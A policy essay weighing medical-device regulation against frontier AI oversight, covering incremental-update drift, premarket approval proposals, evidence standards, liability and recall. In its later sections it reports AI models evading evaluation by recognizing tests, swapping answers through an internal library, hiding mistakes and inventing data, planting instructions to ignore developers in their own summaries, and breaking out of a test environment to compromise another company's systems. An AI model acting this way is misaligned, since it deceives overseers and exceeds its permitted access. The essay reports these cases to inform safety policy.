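How much the good record of older models adds to the evidence about a new one depends on whether the tests of old and new models could fail for the same reason. Suppose each set of tests has a 20 percent chance of missing hidden misalignment. If the two sets fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. If both fail because the models recognize a test and behave well during it, the figure could be close to 20 percent, and the older models' record would add almost nothing. Anthropic's report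 lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

### Can small steps add up?

Suppose a company fully assesses a model that scores 50 on a test of hacking ability. It then releases an update every month, each scoring 3 points higher than the last, and repeats the full assessment only after a gain of 10 points. If it compares each update with the previous month's version, it will never repeat the assessment, even though the model will score 86 after a year. If it instead compares each update with the last version it fully assessed, it will repeat the assessment at the fourth update, which scores 62.

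Google's framework uses the second kind of comparison, which avoids the drift that Feng and colleagues found when each software update was judged only against the version in use. The protection is incomplete because it also depends on Google judging that the 12-point gain undermined its earlier safety case.

Anthropic's main protection against a series of small increases is the six-month deadline for its next Risk Report. Its test for extra analysis could miss these increases because the baseline includes models analyzed only in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. If Anthropic published a system card with every monthly update, each model would score only 3 points above the last one analyzed. But the score could rise by no more than about 18 points before the next Risk Report was due.

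A third option is to compare every new model with a fixed reference model. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than the company liked. It is easier to tell whether a model is clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This approach reverses the logic of the 510(k), because the comparison determines when the developer must produce more evidence, not when it can produce less. The work increases over time, since eventually every new frontier model will exceed the reference.

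Under the European code, a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one goes through a reduced process. Samwald and colleagues left unclear whether that model could then serve as the reference for the next one. If it could, small gains could accumulate into drift, as they do along a chain of predicates. The code requires a reference model to have completed the "full" process, which suggests that a model assessed through the reduced process wouldn't qualify. On that reading, ten successive models would all have to match the same fully assessed original. But a developer could argue that a model completed the full process if it validly used an exemption within it, and the text doesn't expressly rule this out.

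### The case for comparing models

The code treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so a company that updated its model every two weeks could not finish evaluating one update before the next was ready. Repeating every test for each update would force it to delay useful fixes, including safety fixes, or rush the tests.

Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and said the extra time had produced better results. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is plausible, because a hurried evaluator may miss what a model can do, though a company also has an obvious interest in testing less often.

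Comparison also makes more sense for some AI updates than for many devices. A developer often starts with the same trained model, changes only the last stage of its training, and can run identical tests on the old and new versions in an afternoon. Two hip implants can't be compared this way because patients will have them for twenty years.

These comparisons are trustworthy to the extent that one model's results predict the next one's. The FDA relaxed its requirements for bile-duct stents only after bench tests had been shown to predict results in patients reliably. An AI developer could check its quick comparisons in a similar way, by taking models that also had a full assessment and counting how often the comparison missed a problem that the full assessment found.

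Anthropic's early experience is a reason for caution. Its first policy called for a "6x scaling buffer," a margin meant to keep a model's test results useful as the company moved to larger models. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. The August 2026 Risk Report lists possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation.

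That same month, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a few days of new tests on Astra, an upcoming model, had shown significant advances in coding and hacking. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its framework. It also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before more of its staff could use the model. A good safety record for the previous model would not have revealed the change, but comparing both models on fresh tests might have, provided that OpenAI did so before people began relying on Astra.

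## Whether the device record carries over to AI

OpenAI learned of the jump in Astra's abilities because it chose to run new tests. Several researchers want the law to require such tests and to keep a model off the market until a regulator accepts the results. This idea is often called "an FDA for AI." Its critics expect delays, high costs and tests that don't work. Fifty years of device regulation can help settle the argument, but only where AI products resemble devices in the ways that affected how device regulation worked.

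### Proposals for approval before release

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) bases a detailed plan on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A company would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. The company would later run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would get a document stating how the company may deploy it and which safety measures must continue.

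One requirement might be that the model must not help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. The company might propose giving 50 students the model and another 50 an ordinary search engine, then comparing how far each group gets with a harmless virus. The company and the regulator would agree on the pass mark before anyone saw a result.

Salvador expects several difficulties. A company might use an unapproved model inside its own offices. The regulator might leave something important off its list, or accept an experiment that doesn't measure what it should. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The process could also slow American developers.

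To show that approval can work, Salvador cites American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths from 2010 until the report appeared, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes crashes abroad, including two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people after the FAA certified the plane as a change to an older design.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on the FDA's treatment of Class III medical software to propose regulation for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. The institute recommends one approval gate for the model itself and another for products that use it in high-risk areas. Developers would bear the burden of proof, and outside auditors would take part. The institute thinks an EU-wide AI agency would need far more funding than Britain's civil aviation regulator, which has more than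 1,000 staff.

The main reason for checking before sale is that enforcement often comes long after the harm, too late to repair it, as AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* observes. The transvaginal mesh orders are a good example of this delay.

In 2024, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered the plausibility and pitfalls of an FDA for AI. Carpenter helped develop the model in which approval gives users confidence. According to AI Frontiers' *Daniel Carpenter*, his recent research includes mathematical models of underwriting for catastrophic AI risk. Insurers could also act as gatekeepers by refusing to cover a dangerous AI model.

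AI companies used to be more open to the idea. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), industry leaders were calling for stronger standards in early 2023, and major developers later agreed in principle to testing before release. Salvador lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among the supporters of approval. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would instead make the government prove that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) supports rules that get stronger with experience and public institutions that test models before release, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to letting a regulator refuse a release.

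Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, went further that month. He wants companies to convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He compared models with drugs, which he said need about a billion dollars' worth of work to satisfy the FDA, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*).

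As Hinton's comparison shows, "FDA-style" regulation can mean very different evidence requirements. The FDA requires extensive trials for new drugs but usually none for a 510(k) device. A law could require approval for AI and still require very little evidence.

### Delay, cost and tests that may not work

The critics' most concrete complaint is that the FDA moves too slowly. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (Dreyer and Hillis, 2026) argues that outdated regulation can drive innovation abroad and that the FDA should have moved beyond its current approach to clinical AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly warns that the United States could lose its leadership in medical AI.

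How much this matters depends on how long a review takes. Premarket approval of a device takes about ten months on average. If a developer replaced its best model once a year, a ten-month review would leave about two months to sell each one. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much shorter review. Under his plan, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* analyzes, companies would submit frontier models to an industry-funded body up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first and compulsory later.

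The cost of approval could also protect the largest companies from competition. If approval cost $1 billion, a company with $50 billion in annual sales would pay 2 percent of a year's revenue, while one with $500 million would pay two years' revenue. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts this risk and suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. But the number of users is a poor guide to danger, since one user could misuse a model to help make weapons. Salvador notes that training a frontier model already cost over $100 million in 2024, so few small companies were competing anyway.

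Testing is the harder problem. AI Now Institute (2024) thinks the FDA's approach carries over best to finished applications, where a tester can check whether the product does its job safely. For a foundation model, a tester would have to identify every possible kind of harm in advance, which may be impossible. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which addresses failures that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide.

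The Council on Foreign Relations analysis adds that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate can't establish the safety of a system that changes the day after it is issued. It still favors having a regulator, but wants AI companies' money to fund shared testing tools rather than the people who define "safe." Otherwise, it warns, AI oversight could repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid for their own ratings.

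Other critics want some checks but no approval agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would normally rely on existing laws for each industry. He thinks it could be practical to require companies to evaluate a model before using it to build the next one, but asks who would set the criteria. Audits raise the same question, because auditors also need criteria.

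### How much evidence should come before the rules?

Some opponents of new AI laws oppose any action until there is better evidence of harm. In his 2024 veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science." That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit to strong measures. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a later version of their argument published in *Science* in 2025, also called for policy that speeds up the production of evidence.

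Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before regulating can stop anyone from collecting it. They distinguish rules about what a company may do, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how it must do it, such as a requirement for nutrition labels. If scientists know little about an ingredient, that may be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require the label now.

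They also argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a disaster may have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. In February 2025 they found that the US federal government had only one of the 15 in place, an AI safety institute. States have since filled part of the gap. Illinois now has a frontier AI law, as do California and New York, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

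Casper and colleagues argue partly from history. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies asked for more evidence to delay rules that turned out to be justified, and the paper quotes a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to wait for "reasonably positive evidence" about smoking. Like a study that looks only at recalled devices, these examples leave out the cases where the feared harm never occurred. We would need those cases too to know whether calls for more evidence are usually a bad sign.

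They also found that the 2024 article didn't disclose ties between five of its 17 authors and for-profit companies. Readers should know that, but it doesn't refute the argument.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues want strong evidence for strong measures, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing them. Both leave room for rules that produce information without much burden. Casper and colleagues' argument therefore supports disclosure and outside testing better than it supports an approval gate, because a regulator that can refuse a release limits what a company may do. The argument is also most convincing for the least burdensome measures. Registering a model takes a few forms, but an outside risk assessment can take weeks of expert work.

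### Five conditions

For devices, lighter rules seem safest when engineers understand how the product fails and when lawsuits or recalls can deal with what goes wrong. Rogers's findings on mature technology and liability support this, although the evidence on liability is weak. Five questions help show whether the same would hold for an AI product. The table lists the answers for a program that ranks job applicants and for a frontier model.

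| Question | Hiring program | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Do engineers know how it fails? | Mostly | Only in part |
| Can victims collect damages? | Yes, if they find out and can prove it | Not after a catastrophe |
| Can people see the harm and trace it? | In the employer's records, but rarely as an applicant | Sometimes |
| Can the maker withdraw it? | Yes | Yes on its own servers, but not after publishing the model |
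| Can testers keep up with new versions? | Usually | Often not |

### A hiring program

Suppose an employer uses the program on 10,000 applicants, half of them over 40. It invites 20 percent of the younger applicants to an interview and 15 percent of the older ones, so 250 fewer older people get an invitation than if both groups were invited at the 20 percent rate.

Engineers know to look for this kind of failure, because a program trained on past hiring decisions can copy the prejudices behind them. An auditor could find the gap in an afternoon, and it is much too large to be due to chance. The auditor would still have to check whether the two groups had similar qualifications.

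Applicants can't see the difference in rejection rates from their own results, because most people in both groups were rejected, 85 percent of the older applicants and 80 percent of the younger ones. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, as saying that "there really hasn't been massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. If nobody compares the records, we would expect to see little evidence of discrimination, whether it is rare or common. Lending is somewhat more open, because US lenders have to give rejected applicants their main reasons.

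Lawsuits therefore deter the company less than its ability to pay would suggest. If each of the 250 people lost $20,000, the total harm would be $5 million, which a company with $50 million in assets could afford. But if only one victim in 20 brought a successful claim, in Shavell's model the company would take only as much care as if the harm were $250,000.

Liability can even reduce the evidence. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against writing about dangers in emails, because a victim's lawyer may use those emails in court. A software company that fears lawsuits might decide never to compare older and younger applicants unless a law required it to.

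The remaining conditions are favorable. The company can switch the program off, and the employer can return to human screeners and reconsider the 250 applicants, though some of the jobs will be gone. Before releasing a new version, the company can run it on the same 10,000 applications and check whether the gap has grown. Testing is harder if the program relies on another company's general-purpose model, because an update to that model could change the rankings without warning.

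Dropping the requirement for outside review before sale might therefore do limited harm, as long as the employer keeps records and auditors can see them. If the law also stopped requiring those records, hardly anyone could notice the 250 missing interviews.

### A frontier model

#### Unknown failures

Engineers have a much less complete list of what can go wrong with a frontier model than with a medical device. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. Many of the concerns that were theoretical then have since become real, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

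A month later, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, models in separate training exercises used an internal software library as a message board to swap answers. Few checklists would have included that. But Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. Leaked passwords and poorly isolated test environments are old problems, although a model exploiting them by itself is new.

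OpenAI now thinks a developer should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained with rewards for succeeding at tasks, before continuing it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, the company says it aspires to make this documentation a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. It acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. This is a problem for Salvador's comparison with aircraft, since the FAA can draw its requirements from a long history of known failures.

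#### Hidden harm and voluntary reports

A broken heart lead may go unnoticed for a while, but it doesn't hide the break. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data during training, according to Fried and Sabin. Another model put instructions to ignore its developers in summaries of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

Harm is easier to trace when it affects a company with good records. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI investigated and published an account. A thousand small errors in reports that people wrote with a model's help would be far harder to trace.

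OpenAI has given itself six business days to disclose incidents that are ready to publish and 12 to disclose those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other companies, will take longer, so the public may wait longest when outsiders are affected. The earliest of the six incidents happened the previous October, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

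State laws now require reports of some serious AI incidents. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants reports of near misses, and wants companies that build on a model to report as well as its developer. Device makers have had to report injuries for decades and still leave many out, so a legal duty alone won't produce a complete record.

#### Who would pay

Frontier developers already face some liability for negligence, as Salvador notes, but it is often unclear how courts would apply it. If a bank's chatbot gives ruinous advice, the fault could lie with the bank, the chatbot's builder or the underlying model's developer. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for laws that divide responsibility among the companies in this chain. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, argues that the lack of agreed safety standards makes liability more uncertain in court.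 It adds that legal protections for makers of traditional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail. The draft SAFE AI Act, which is not law, would make developers liable for some harms.

Clearer law would help with ordinary harms but not with catastrophes that would cost more than the developer could pay. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the shortfall, though insurers would have to set premiums without any past catastrophes to learn from.

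#### Stopping a model

In 1937 a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that contained a deadly solvent. According to Salvador, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died by then. The FDA could recover the medicine because each bottle was in only one place.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop it much faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards from training to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reports that OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Its system can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

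Most device recalls take far longer than the halt system's 35 seconds, but those 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic monitor detects a problem. If a model misbehaves undetected for three weeks, the halt system does little to shorten the exposure. It also can't retrieve data that the model has already sent elsewhere.

None of this works once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy them and run the model on their own computer. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants hosting sites to remove dangerous models, which would slow their spread, but a site can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. A developer who finds a serious fault can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, so the last chance to prevent harm is before release.

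Holding a model back is the surest remedy, and companies sometimes choose it. In September 2026 OpenAI applied a standard it had set itself and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

#### Constant change

The transformer, the design behind today's frontier models, dates from 2017, so it is well under Rogers's rough 30-year mark for device types. The models have changed so much since then that people probably understand them less well than the design's age suggests.

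A model's abilities can also change without new training, for example when its developer gives it access to email or payments. A 30-day review before release would miss these changes unless the developer had to report them. This is less of a problem for the hiring program, because its job stays the same.

### What "predictably weaken" would require

A rule can weaken assurance without causing a single injury. To predict that a lighter rule will do so, we would have to expect three things before seeing any particular product:

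- Developers would produce less evidence if the law required less.
- The missing evidence would have been informative.
- Nothing else would replace it.

It is uncertain whether developers would produce less evidence. Many makers of medical AI report clinical studies even though the FDA often doesn't require them, and OpenAI tested and held back GPT-6.1 Astra on its own initiative. But a company that tests voluntarily can stop when a competitor gets ahead, and it can choose not to publish a bad result. Some evidence would likely be lost, and evidence that outsiders can check is even more likely to be lost.

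How informative that evidence would have been depends on the test. Suppose 5 percent of new models are dangerous. A good test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models, a poor one catches 20 percent, and both wrongly reject 5 percent of the safe ones. A model that passes the good test then has about a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 4.2 percent for one that passes the poor test. With no test, the chance would be 5 percent, so dropping the good test would make approved models about nine times as likely to be dangerous, while dropping the poor one would change little.

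A good test exists for the hiring program, but nobody can yet say how good the tests for frontier models are, so the size of any loss is hard to predict. But a lighter rule could also keep poor tests from improving, because a developer has less reason to invest in a better test if nobody requires the results. For the same reason, better evaluation methods are among Salvador's most urgent recommendations.

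The two products differ most in how far other evidence can replace what a lighter rule removes. If the law keeps an employer's records open to auditors, the auditors can recover much of what a review of the hiring program before sale would have shown. All three conditions are therefore met only if the law drops both the review and the records. For a frontier model on its developer's servers, monitoring after release can replace part of the lost evidence, provided that someone outside the company can see the results. If a model's weights are public, nobody can monitor most of its use or withdraw it, so removing a test that works would predictably weaken assurance.

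The prediction covers only whether assurance would rise or fall. The device record can't show how many people would be hurt, because Rogers studied only devices whose risks the FDA thought it could control.

In the United States, a lighter federal rule would also have little to remove. No federal statute yet requires frontier developers to show that their models are safe, so Congress would mostly be deciding whether to require evidence that companies now provide voluntarily. Required evidence is more likely to be lost in Europe, where the law already imposes such duties, and in any state whose stronger rules a federal law might override.
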